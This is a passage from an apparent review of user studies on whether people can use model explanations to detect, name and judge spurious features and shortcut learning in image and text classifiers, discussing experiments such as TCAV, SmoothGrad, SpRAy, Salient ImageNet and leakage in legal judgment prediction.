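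The researchers randomly assigned the participants to two groups and told only one of them explicitly about possible spurious features. People judged dog-breed models with the help of a SmoothGrad heatmap, TCAV concept scores, a ranking of influential training examples, or no explanation. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, again from 1 to 5, and gave a reason. These were the median ratings:

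| Explanation | Unwarned, sound model | Unwarned, faulty model | Warned, sound model | Warned, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective without a warning, because no unwarned group clearly rejected the faulty model. Among the warned groups, only the one given TCAV scores rejected it, with a median of 2. This is probably because concept scores are named. Someone who has heard about hospital tags can look for a score labelled "tag", whereas with a heatmap they have to work out what the bright patch means.

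But the results look better when the sound and faulty models are compared. Among unwarned people, those given heatmaps or concept scores (TCAV) gave the sound model a median rating of 4 and the faulty one 3, while the control group gave both models 4. If a hospital used only models with a median rating of 4 or more, it would have accepted only the sound model based on the heatmap or TCAV group's ratings, but both models based on the control group's. The explanations seem to have given people some useful information, even though a rating of 3 is a weak objection.

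The heatmap result is a little surprising, since the SmoothGrad maps in the same paper highlighted the tag almost as strongly for sound dog-breed models as for faulty ones. The two findings would be consistent if participants saw the sound model applied only to photographs without the planted feature.

The warning lowered the TCAV group's median by one point for both models, so the gap between the models stayed the same. In signal detection terms, these people became stricter but no better at telling the models apart, as far as medians can show. The SmoothGrad group's medians didn't change. The warning was not much use to the control group, who had no means of checking for a shortcut. Their median for the sound model fell from 4 to 3 and their median for the faulty model stayed at 4, so the warning made them doubt the wrong model.

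### What the medians leave out

Very different sets of judgements can have the same median. If five people rate a faulty model and all answer 3, the median is 3 and nobody has rejected the model. If they answer 1, 2, 3, 5 and 5, the median is still 3, but two of them have rejected it. Calculating hit and false-alarm rates requires the number of people who rejected each model, but the paper reports medians and box plots instead.

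The significance tests, which compare each group's mean rating with the control group's, also show how coarse the medians are. Among unwarned people judging the sound model, the heatmap and TCAV groups both differed significantly from the controls, although all three groups had a median of 4. Among warned people judging the faulty model, the heatmap group had a median of 3 and the controls 4, but their means did not differ significantly.

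The study also doesn't show whether machine-learning expertise helped, because the appendix counts participants by experience but doesn't break down their ratings the same way. The 30 researchers may have caught the shortcut while the 52 people with no familiarity missed it, or the two groups may have done equally well. Cardozo and colleagues argue that existing evaluations of explanations have serious weaknesses, but their own test doesn't answer this question either, because it used a classifier as the judge.

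### An explanation that gives the answer away

If people make poor decisions with a heatmap, the heatmap may be uninformative or they may be misreading it. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) separated these possibilities by adding an artificial "oracle" heatmap drawn from the correct answers.

Participants with some machine-learning experience compared two models meant to detect buses and trains. One was trained on correct labels. The other was trained on images of cars, vans and trucks labelled "bus or train", so it worked as a car detector. Participants studied 32 examples with both models' answers, then answered 12 questions about which model was more likely to be right on a given image and three about which model to use at a station.

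Some people saw heatmaps only while studying the examples, and others also saw them during the questions. The real heatmaps came from SmoothGrad and GradCAM, which produces coarser maps from the network's later layers. The oracle heatmaps followed simple rules, such as highlighting a vehicle whenever the model detected a bus or train. During the questions, the difference between the two models' oracle heatmaps always indicated the right answer.

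| Heatmap | Accuracy, heatmaps with examples only | Accuracy, heatmaps with examples and questions |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| GradCAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

People without heatmaps were right 67.8% of the time. None of the six groups with heatmaps, including the people who saw the oracle for every question, differed significantly from them.

The study was too small to show that the heatmaps had no effect. Its 42 usable participants were split into seven groups of five to seven people. Im and colleagues say they could have missed very small improvements, but they could easily have missed large ones too. The 12-point gain in the SmoothGrad group that saw heatmaps only with the examples did not pass their test.

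The published margins of error match a calculation that treats every answer as independent, even when six people gave 90 answers. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The same caution applies to the drop to 48.9% with SmoothGrad, which came close to statistical significance.

In their written comments, five of the 12 people with the oracle mentioned that one model mistook cars and other vehicles for buses or trains, compared with three of the 24 people with real heatmaps and one of the six with no heatmaps. The oracle seems to have helped people notice the fault, but that didn't clearly improve their choices. Im and colleagues suggest that some participants knew about the mistakes with cars but didn't see them as the main difference between the models.

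In a second task, people predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer. If the model had found no bus or train in the original image, blurring did not change its answer. Five of the six people without heatmaps described this pattern, but only three of the 24 with real heatmaps did. Reading each heatmap closely may have distracted people from this simple pattern.

The faulty model in this study had learned from wrong labels, and Im and colleagues note that they did not test spurious correlations, so the study is indirect evidence about shortcuts. It suggests that a more accurate heatmap would not be enough on its own, because people also have to understand the map and apply it to the decision.

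### Explanations that leave the shortcut out

An explanation can also make people trust a faulty model more. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested this in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, using a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. The model ignored grades and class rank, and predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass.

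Since most candidates pass, this crude rule was right 93.7% of the time. Predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time, but the participants did not know that.

The 83 participants, recruited online, each reviewed eight candidates. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about who had developed the model. A second group also saw the model's accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All the extra information was correct, but none of it showed which features the model used.

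People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also gave it a higher trust score than the first group, 25.3 against 16.8. In the first group, 12 of 28 people raised a problem with race or gender in their comments, and fewer did so in the groups with more information. But the groups did not differ significantly when asked directly about gender bias or overall bias. Only three of the 83 participants partly identified the information that mattered most to the model, and none identified it fully.

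As in the wolf experiment, everyone judged a faulty model, so the study measures misplaced trust but not false alarms. Trust fell in the wolf experiment, where the explanations highlighted the snow, but rose here, where the extra information described everything except the model's rule. An engineer who hasn't been warned and is looking at heatmaps of untagged X-rays is in a similar position, because nothing on the screen shows the tag and a neat display may reassure her.

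### Why the results differ

The wolf experiment made the shortcut unusually easy to catch. The students knew about spurious correlations, and the researchers asked them how the classifier worked before showing any explanations. Twelve students mentioned the snow at that point, so for many the explanation confirmed a suspicion. This fits the 2022 advice from Adebayo and colleagues to use explanations to test for a particular visible feature one already suspects. The participants in their study who were not warned had no such suspicion.

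The choice of examples also helped. In two of the ten photographs, the animal and the background suggested different answers. A wrong prediction on such a photograph, such as calling a husky on snow a wolf, is strong evidence against the classifier. In the 2020 study, the test images kept the backgrounds from training, so the predictions were much less likely to reveal the problem. In the newsgroup experiment, workers chose better when a program selected documents that covered the classifiers' most important words than when it selected documents at random.

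But seeing many errors is not always enough. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study by Groce and colleagues in which people looked at many errors on the same newsgroup data without noticing its serious problems.

Snow is also easy to see and name, and people know that it isn't part of a wolf. The same is true of an author's name in a newsgroup post. A blurred background is much harder to notice, and heatmaps often fail to mark it. People can miss a model's faults even when the model is simple enough to read directly. In a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, described in Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 paper, people saw the coefficients of a house-price model (the numbers that show how much each feature counts) and still had trouble finding its mistakes.

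Finally, participants in the experiments made different kinds of judgement. People can choose the better of two classifiers just by comparing them, but to decide whether one model is good enough to sell they also need a standard, and two people who notice the same fault may set different standards. In the 2020 study, most people who saw the model with the shortcut said that its heatmap had missed the part they expected, yet some still recommended it.

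Another common task is to predict what a model will answer. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test with husky and wolf photographs in which the model had got half of the examples shown wrong, so that participants couldn't succeed just by recognising the animals. It also reports that people were worse at predicting a model's answers when given uninformative explanations than when given none. But someone can predict that a model will call a husky on snow a wolf without having decided whether to use the model where it never snows.

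## Finding and naming the feature

A person can reject a model without being able to name the feature it relies on, but repairing the model usually requires naming it. Naming the feature is easiest when the person already has a list of possible features.

### Choosing from a list

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, tested 240 people on computer-generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each animal is made of four spine blocks and four leg blocks. One pair of legs sits towards the middle of the body on a Peeky and further out on a Stretchy. The position of these legs is the core feature, measured from 0 to 1. Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies have values from 0.48, so an animal with a value between 0.48 and 0.52 could be either.

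The researchers then planted two spurious features, colour and block shape. When the legs were ambiguous, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, while animals with clear leg positions had more evenly mixed colours. Block shape was random when the legs were ambiguous, but among animals with clear leg positions, Peekies mostly had cubic blocks and Stretchies mostly had round ones. Colour therefore gives a model information that the legs do not, whereas shape adds nothing to what the legs already show. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the label.

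Because a program drew the pictures, the researchers could change one attribute at a time and see how the trained model reacted.

| Attribute changed | Answers that flipped | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Position of legs | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Colour of animal | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Shape of blocks | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Bending of body | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Colour of background | 2.6% | 0.006 |

Here R² measures how much of the change in the model's score can be predicted linearly from the change in the attribute. Bending the body flipped nearly as many answers as changing the blocks' shape, but in no consistent direction. The model had learned to use legs, colour and, more weakly, shape, though it did not need shape.

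The participants were laypeople with a university degree, recruited online. They watched three short tutorial videos and had to pass tests on them, so they had the domain expertise the task required but not machine-learning expertise. Each saw one of three displays:

- The baseline was a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by the model's score from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy". It contained no explanation.
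- The counterfactual images showed a picture changing step by step as the model's score moved from one animal towards the other.
- The concept display showed groups of pictures with highlighted regions. A program had found these concepts in the model's internal activity, and they had no names.

The model itself generated the counterfactual images, using a network that can run backwards. The network turns a picture x into a list of numbers z and calculates the score wᵀz + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Adding αw to z raises the score by αwᵀw, and running the network backwards from z + αw produces the altered picture. This method doesn't need a separate image generator, which could add changes of its own.

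Participants rated each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the model. These are the shares of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%:

| Attribute | Baseline | Counterfactual images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
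| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

People with the concept display did worse than a coin toss, so it misled them. Four in five thought the background mattered. Many had expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and every time, but colour, shape and legs occupy the same part of the picture, so highlighting that part doesn't show which of them matters. This result applies to concepts that a program finds and leaves unnamed. By contrast, in the study of hospital tags by Adebayo and colleagues, people who had been warned rejected the faulty model because of scores for named concepts.

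The overall difference between counterfactual images and the baseline was not significant. The images did help with colour, the harder of the two planted features, but they also caused more false alarms about the background, which 21% of people called relevant, compared with 4% in the baseline group. The background did change slightly in the counterfactual images, by about a tenth as much as the animal's colour. Twenty-one people mentioned noticing these changes, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered. Sixt and colleagues had not planned these comparisons of single attributes, though they corrected for the number of tests.

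The baseline did well because a sorted grid can show any visible attribute. Sorting X-rays by a model's score would similarly gather the ones with a hospital tag at one end. Sixt and colleagues also mention a real case in which Twitter users noticed, just by looking at the outputs, that the site's image-cropping program favoured white people over people of colour.

People still need some statistical sense to read a sorted grid, because a shortcut is often only a tendency and anyone who drops a suspicion at the first exception will miss it. One participant saw both blue Stretchies and blue Peekies and ruled colour out, reasoning that a relevant colour would belong to only one animal. Most people who reasoned this way failed to identify colour as relevant. Others noted that Peekies were more likely to be blue and accepted the exceptions.

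The scores probably overstate how well ordinary users would do. After reading the written answers, the researchers excluded 48 of the 240 people, mostly for badly misunderstanding the task. They removed 9 from the baseline group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group, so the explanations seem to have confused more people than the sorted grid did. The list of attributes also helped participants a lot, and an engineer would not have a list of five candidates that includes "hospital tag".

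Naming the feature may not change what people do, either. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that participants said a model was fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

### Describing a pattern in words

Without a list, people have to describe the pattern themselves, and a large model uses many patterns. The final layer of a standard image classifier may combine 2,048 internal features for each class, where each feature is a number that rises when the network detects some pattern in the image.

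Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, made the list shorter. They kept the internal features and refitted the final layer with a penalty on its weights β. The new layer minimises

prediction error + λ [ (1 − α) · ½ Σβ² + α Σ|β| ]

The last term pushes most weights to exactly zero, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between its two parts. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 20 to 30 features per class were enough to reach 72.2% accuracy, down from 74.0%.

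Looking only at the heaviest features of an ordinary model is a poor substitute for using a sparse layer. When the researchers kept just the ten heaviest features per class in the original layer, accuracy dropped to 58%. Without those ten, the layer still reached 55%, so a person who named all ten would have left much of the model's behaviour unexplained. The sparse layer reached 70% with only its top ten features and 11% without them.

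Crowd workers could make some use of the shorter list. They saw pictures of five features that the model used for an unnamed class, and chose which of three photographs best matched that class. Their choices agreed with the model 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary layer, which is barely above the 33% expected from guessing.

Other workers then named the features. For each one, they saw photographs that strongly activated it, three from each of two classes. The researchers used two classes because photographs of one class have many things in common, most of which do not activate the feature. The workers said whether the photographs shared a visual pattern, described it in their own words and marked whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. They identified a shared pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer. Their descriptions included a chain-link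 fence for the class "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel".

Even if people agree that the photographs share a fence, something else may activate the feature, since baseball photographs also share grass and caps. A related experiment by Wong and colleagues suggests, though, that people can usually see what a feature responds to. For more than 30% of the sparse model's mistakes, switching off one feature corrected the answer. In 71% of cases, workers who did not know the classes said that a picture of the top feature for the wrong answer matched the photograph, compared with 17% for a feature chosen at random. The workers only had to recognise a pattern, which is easier than describing one.

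### Sorting a model's failures into groups

A person can also start from the model's mistakes. What many of them have in common may point to the shortcut. Researchers call a part of the data on which the model does unusually badly a slice, and the search for such parts slice discovery.

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) presents a system of this kind called Barlow. It takes its features from a network trained to resist small deliberate changes to images, because such features are easier to visualize. It then trains a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features, to predict where the inspected model fails. For each resulting group of images, the practitioner sees the error rate, the share of all errors that fall into the group, and pictures of the feature that defines it.

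For example, when one model answered "Rhodesian Ridgeback", it was wrong 20.9% of the time. Among those images where a feature resembling a dog collar was weak, it was wrong 31.8% of the time, and that group accounted for 46% of the errors. The model seems to have learned that these dogs wear collars.

The researchers tested whether people could understand such features. They showed 1,200 visualisations to 312 crowd workers, who on average rated more than 800 of them as easy to describe and were confident in their descriptions. These ratings measure how sure people felt. Workers preferred heatmaps to images altered to exaggerate the feature, though about a third found both useful.

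Next, 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft each examined the failures for two classes. All 14 could describe the features in at least one case, and 10 could in both. The first case came from a set with features that crowd workers had found easy to describe, which makes the 14 out of 14 less impressive. The other four saw features that mixed two things, such as sky and wires, or could not tell how the images changed as the feature grew stronger. They wanted more examples.

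Nobody had planted a feature in this model, so the study had no known feature to check answers against. It shows that most practitioners can name a group of failures, but the name could be wrong. Dogs without collars may also be photographed from further away or in different places, and a decision tree shows only that errors are more common in that group. Singla and colleagues describe the collar as correlated with correct answers, not as their cause.

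Some users still failed to identify bugs with a tool that offered more kinds of explanation. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, gave 18 practitioners an interactive program for examining a bird species classifier. Users could look at heatmaps, read written summaries, and search for concepts such as a cactus in pictures of the Gila woodpecker. Two-thirds of them identified bugs. They combined several kinds of explanation and worked in no standard order.

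Some participants misread the explanations and identified the wrong bugs, which Balayn and colleagues attributed to confirmation bias. A person who already suspects the cactus, for example, will tend to notice the heatmaps that highlight it. Because the participants' job was to look for bugs, the two-thirds figure also doesn't measure how often they would report a bug in a sound model.

Before building the program, the researchers interviewed practitioners about how they would examine an image model. The practitioners typically formed a hypothesis from a single image and then checked it against others. Some wished for counts, such as the share of woodpecker pictures in which the model looked at a cactus. None of them used the existing automatic methods for debugging models.

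### Clustering heatmaps when the answer is known

Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, is a method for going through many explanations at once. A program makes a heatmap h for every image and scores the similarity of each pair, for example by

sᵢⱼ = exp( −‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ² )

where σ sets how quickly the score falls as two heatmaps become less alike. From these scores it calculates a position for each image, so that images with similar heatmaps lie close together. A person then looks at the clusters and works out what the images in each one share. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, half of the zeros were red and everything else was white. SpRAy separated the zeros that the model recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape.

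Delzer and Bender, both machine-learning researchers, tested the method more severely. They wanted to use SpRAy to label each image by its spurious feature, and they knew which feature to look for in each of their nine training sets. Eight of the sets formed four pairs, each built from the same images. In the symmetric version of a pair, the feature was rare in one class and common in the other, and in the asymmetric version it was evenly split in one class and rare in the other. Most sets had 1,000 images, with only ten in the smallest group.

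| What the model predicts | Spurious feature | Labels from SpRAy |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of background | 82–100% right in every group, both versions |
| Smiling | Opacity of a watermark | Usable for one version, only 20% right in its worst group |
| Blond hair | Gender | Unusable for both versions |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Colour cast from the hospital | Usable for one version, 65% right in its worst group |
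| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of follicle | 63–97% right, one version |

One sentence in the paper lists the symmetric smiling set among the failures, but the tables report labels for that set and none for the asymmetric one. The 20% also comes from the symmetric set, in which ten people who were not smiling had a bold watermark. SpRAy's cluster for them contained 30 images, only six of which belonged there. Someone looking through those 30 faces without knowing the answer would have had little reason to think of a watermark.

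In two cases, the clusters formed around something other than the intended feature. Some tissue images from one hospital had a black bar across part of the picture, and in the symmetric set these all happened to show healthy tissue. Their heatmaps stood out more than those of the small group the researchers were looking for. In the blond hair case, the images often grouped by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender suspect that background colour had become linked to hair colour in their sample. If so, the clusters may have revealed a real shortcut that nobody had intended, but the researchers had no labels to check this. Someone who did not know about the intended feature would have had no reason to keep looking after finding the bar or the background colour.

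The researchers' knowledge probably helped a good deal even where the method worked. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they drew the cluster boundaries by eye on two-dimensional maps. They tried many settings, such as taking the heatmaps from different layers of the network, and judged the results against an answer they already had. One way of drawing the maps tended to split the largest group into pieces, and they warn that this could mislead someone who does not know how many strategies the model has. They doubt that a practitioner without prior knowledge of the spurious feature could reproduce their results.

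The conditions were hard because the groups were very small and most of the features varied only by degree. Every face had a watermark, for example, and only its opacity differed, whereas the watermark in the original SpRAy work was either present or absent. The blond-hair models also relied less on their spurious feature than most of the others did, so there was less to find. Labelling every image is also a stricter task than naming a feature. Still, a newcomer is unlikely to discover a feature in the clusters if two specialists who already know what it is can't make it appear there.

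### From a few cases to a general claim

"The model relies on the hospital tag" is a claim about thousands of X-rays, including ones nobody has looked at yet, but people usually base such claims on a handful of explained examples. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) shows how wrong such claims can be, using a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

In one review, the word "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.48, meaning that it pushed the answer strongly towards "positive", and the word "for" had a score of −0.02. It's tempting to conclude that the model gives strongly positive words a lot of weight and ignores small grammatical words. Zhou and colleagues turn such a conclusion into a rule that states which words it covers and which range their scores should fall in. They then measure three things:

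- Coverage is the share of all words that the rule applies to.
- Validity is the share of those words whose scores really do fall in the range.
- Sharpness is, roughly, the share of all scores that fall outside the range. A rule that allows almost any score has low sharpness.

| Rule for words more positive than "memorable" | Coverage | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score between 0.48 and 1 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 99.8% |
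| Score between −0.01 and 1 | 1.6% | 90.4% | 28.6% |

The natural conclusion from the single review was wrong for about 97% of the words it covered. To make it right 90% of the time, the researchers had to widen the range so far that it meant little more than that positive words rarely count against a review. The claim about grammatical words held 64% of the time, even with some leeway. Some fairly neutral words carried great weight, such as "same", which scored −0.82 in "They felt like the same movie to me".

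Delzer and Bender warn that a few examples can also make a faulty model look sound, because many images may lack the spurious feature. If a tag appears in one X-ray out of ten, someone who checks ten X-rays at random has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing no tag. With 30 X-rays, the chance falls to about 4%.

Counting over many cases removes this kind of error, but the count is only as reliable as the explanations. If heatmaps for sound models also mark a hospital tag, a rule such as "the heatmap marks the tag whenever there is one" could have a validity near 100% for both sound and faulty models.

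### Adding and removing the feature

A more direct check is to change the named feature and watch the model's answers, as in the spurious score for planted features. This also works for features that people have named themselves. Wong and colleagues edited photographs to include patterns that crowd workers had described. Adding a chain-link fence made the sparse model answer "ballplayer", and adding water made it answer "snorkel". Some of the edits also made the original model misclassify the photographs.

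They did the same with a text classifier that flags toxic comments. An earlier version had treated the names of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, and its developers had retrained it to remove this bias. The features in the sparse version suggested that the classifier now treated the same words as signs that a comment was harmless. To check, the researchers added "christianity" to the end of comments that the sparse version had correctly called toxic, and its answer changed to "not toxic" for 74.4% of them. The ordinary version had the same problem, though it was much harder to see by inspecting the final layer. Adding the word changed its answer for 62.2% of these comments.

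The test needs a comparison, because almost any change will flip some answers, as bending the imaginary animals' bodies did. In the examples that Wong and colleagues print, the toxic comments started at scores of 0.51 or 0.52 and the boundary was 0.50, so a very small drop in score was enough to flip them. A tester should therefore also add an unrelated word, or paste an equally conspicuous patch onto the X-ray, and compare how many answers each change flips.

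Such a test can also show which of two names for the same pattern is correct. If a practitioner blames the collar but the model responds to the lead attached to it, adding collars without leads will change few of the model's answers.

Removing the feature is a useful second check because a model may also rely on its absence. However, whatever fills the gap can distort the result, as LIME's off-white patches did in the snow pictures.

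Some features are hard to edit. Delzer and Bender describe gender in photographs as a combination of simpler features, including beards, hairstyle, make-up and the shape of the chin and eyebrows. Adding a beard tests only one of these, and an edit that changes all of them may also alter the hair colour that the model is supposed to judge.

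## Judging whether a feature is legitimate

Pasting a chain-link fence into photographs can show that a model relies on fences, but not whether it should, which depends on how the label is determined. Common knowledge is enough to decide whether a model should rely on the snow behind a wolf or an author's name in a newsgroup post.

Technical cases require knowledge that most people lack. Someone who has never studied ovarian follicles can't say whether a follicle's size is a fair sign of its maturity. Common sense can also mislead. *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) mentions an earlier finding that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. This looks like a mistake, but it could be true if doctors treat such patients sooner and more intensively. Asthma would then be a legitimate feature for forecasting how many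 patients will die, but not for deciding who can safely go home, because sending asthma patients home would take away the treatment that kept them alive.

### Four meanings of "spurious"

Researchers also disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics, the word means that the correlation is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, started with a close reading of 65 papers and found very few that used a causal definition. They identified four other standards:

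- Relevance: a model should use features that are relevant to the task.
- Generalisability: it should use features that keep working on new data.
- Human-likeness: it should use features that a person would use for the same task.
- Harmfulness: it should not use features in ways that are socially or ethically harmful.

The metal token on a chest X-ray fails all four. It has nothing to do with the lungs, its position varies between hospitals, no doctor would diagnose from it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt a patient. People with different standards will therefore agree about the token, but they will disagree about other features. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and bright nights, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious, but a model that predicted tides from the brightness of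 the night might do fairly well because the link is stable. A patient's race might also keep predicting a diagnosis at a new hospital, but the hospital might still not want a model to use it.

If researchers simply ask people to mark the spurious features, each person has to choose a standard.

### Rulings by crowd workers

Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked crowd workers to rule on 1,160 internal features of an image classifier. They chose 232 ImageNet classes, a mix of those that their models classified best and worst. For each class, they took the five features with the highest importance, which they defined as

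importance = average activation × weight

The average covers the training images that the model assigns to the class, and the weight is the final layer's weight on the feature for that class.

Workers saw two panels. One showed the five photographs that activated the feature most strongly, with heatmaps of where it responded and copies of the photographs altered to exaggerate it. The other gave the class's name, broader category and definition, along with Wikipedia links and three more photographs. Workers said whether the highlighted pattern was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. They gave a reason and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They earned ten cents a task and about $8 an hour on average, which implies roughly 45 seconds per judgement.

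Five workers judged each feature. The researchers labelled a feature spurious if most workers chose "separate object" or "background", and core if most chose "main object". This gave 160 spurious features (14%) and 1,000 core ones. The spurious features included fingers for "band aid", flowers for "butterfly" and food for "plate". In 93 classes, at least one of the five features was spurious, and all five were spurious for the space bar, miniskirt and seat belt classes.

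Singla and Feizi then checked the labels with a second crowd study. For each of the 160 spurious features, they collected the 65 photographs from the class's training set that activated the feature most. Workers compared the heatmaps of the top five and bottom five of these photographs and said whether both sets focused on the same thing. Most workers said yes for 152 features (95%), so the researchers could extend the labels to thousands of photographs that nobody had judged.

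This check shows that the heatmaps keep marking fingers, not that a model should ignore fingers. A feature that the workers had wrongly ruled spurious could have passed just as easily. The 1,000 features ruled core had no such check.

The researchers also added noise to the marked regions and measured how much a standard model's accuracy fell. For the class "drake", accuracy fell by at least 41.5 percentage points when the noise was in any of the spurious regions, such as the water, but by at most 4.6 points when it was in any of the core regions, such as the bird's head. This is good evidence that the model relies on the water, but the test also assumes that the workers correctly judged which regions were core and which were spurious.

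### What agreement proves

Agreement among workers shows that they saw the same pattern and understood the question the same way. Voting also removes many careless mistakes, but it strengthens whichever answer most workers already favour, even if that answer is wrong. If each worker is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority of five will be right 84% of the time. But if a misleading question leaves each worker right only 30% of the time, the majority will be right only 16% of the time.

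Singla and Feizi ran into this problem in their first trials. They had defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the object's label, so workers judged limbs spurious for "dog", since a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable. The researchers changed the definition to ask whether the feature was part of the object, which makes limbs a core feature, but the workers knew enough about dogs to apply either definition.

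The new definition is clearer, but it depends on where a feature is rather than whether it is legitimate. The keys around a space bar count as spurious because they are not part of it. Yet space bars nearly always have keys around them, people use those keys to recognise space bars, and a model that does the same will rarely go wrong. Counting a spurious feature as core is a more worrying mistake. In the pictures of imaginary animals that Sixt and colleagues used, the planted colour was on the animal's body, so a worker asked where it was would have had to answer "main object", and the colour would have been classed as a core feature. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may miss features such as gender and race, which have no particular location in an image.

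Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, add a test that doesn't depend on votes. They call a spurious feature harmful if it can make the model predict a class when the object isn't in the image, and they say it is unclear whether the features in Salient ImageNet are harmful in this sense. In their study, a machine-learning researcher looked at ten patterns for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, taking about 45 seconds per class, and marked 337 of the patterns as spurious. A second person checked only those 337 and removed 15, so the check could correct false alarms but not find spurious patterns the first person had missed.

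Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained a marked feature but not the object. Four models labeled pictures of bird feeders "hummingbird" when no hummingbird was present, including some pictures with bees on the feeder. Someone still had to decide that a feeder isn't part of a hummingbird, which is easy, but the photographs add evidence that relying on feeders produces wrong answers.

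### Sound features that look wrong

People can also make the opposite error and reject a legitimate feature. Qu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell five-star from one-star Amazon reviews in five product categories. The word "problems" counted towards a positive review because satisfied customers write things like "no more problems". In reviews of car products, "fit" counted towards a negative review because buyers tend to mention fit only when a part doesn't fit.

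The researchers recruited 300 crowd workers and gave each one four words of this kind. For each word, the workers said whether it signalled a positive or negative review, and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The correct answer to the second question was always yes, because the researchers had kept only words whose removal made the classifier significantly worse. The 50 workers who had no help got the sentiment right 50% of the time and both answers right 25% of the time, so when they got the sentiment right, they still rejected the word about half the time.

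The other participants were helped by seeing a pie chart of how many positive and negative training reviews contained the word, up to 50 example reviews, a list of common phrases containing the word, or the pie chart with either the reviews or the phrases. The table shows where each group did significantly better than people with no help. The last column is about whether they could list realistic ways a reviewer might use the word.

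| Help | Sentiment | Whether to use the word | Realistic uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviews and pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phrases and pie chart | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People who saw only the pie chart accepted more of the words but were no better at explaining them. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may lead people to accept a model's behaviour without understanding it. A pie chart for a shortcut, such as a hospital tag on X-rays, would be just as lopsided as one for a sound feature. The phrases are more useful because they show why the word and the label go together.

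But a plausible reason can be wrong. Qu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Schuff and colleagues highlighted random words in reviews as if they were predictive, and participants made up explanations for them.

The study measures only how often people wrongly reject sound words, because every word in it was sound. Someone who accepted everything would have done well on the second question. The study's standard of soundness is also weak, because the words only had to improve accuracy on test reviews from the same source as the training reviews, and a hospital tag would meet that standard too. A better reason to accept "problems" is that we know how people write reviews, but the link may not hold for other products. For example, "minutes" is a good sign for car products ("5 minutes to install") and a bad sign for pet supplies ("broke within minutes").

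### Thirty phrases from employment tribunals

Specialists can disagree as well. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict whether claims in the UK Employment Tribunal will succeed. These predictions are useful only before the decision, so a model should use only what people know by then, and whether a phrase is legitimate depends on when someone could have written it. But tribunals write their public judgments after the decision, and summaries of those judgments can give away the result. Researchers call this leakage, and *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) describes it as a long-recognised leading cause of errors in machine learning.

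One of the models used the 5,000 most common three-word phrases in the case summaries and claim descriptions. Watson and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek, sort these phrases into explicit leakage, implicit leakage and no leakage. It put 200 of them in the two leakage groups. A law professor and a law PhD candidate then independently judged 30 phrases, ten from each of the three groups, without seeing DeepSeek's labels, each phrase's importance to the prediction model or the case outcomes.

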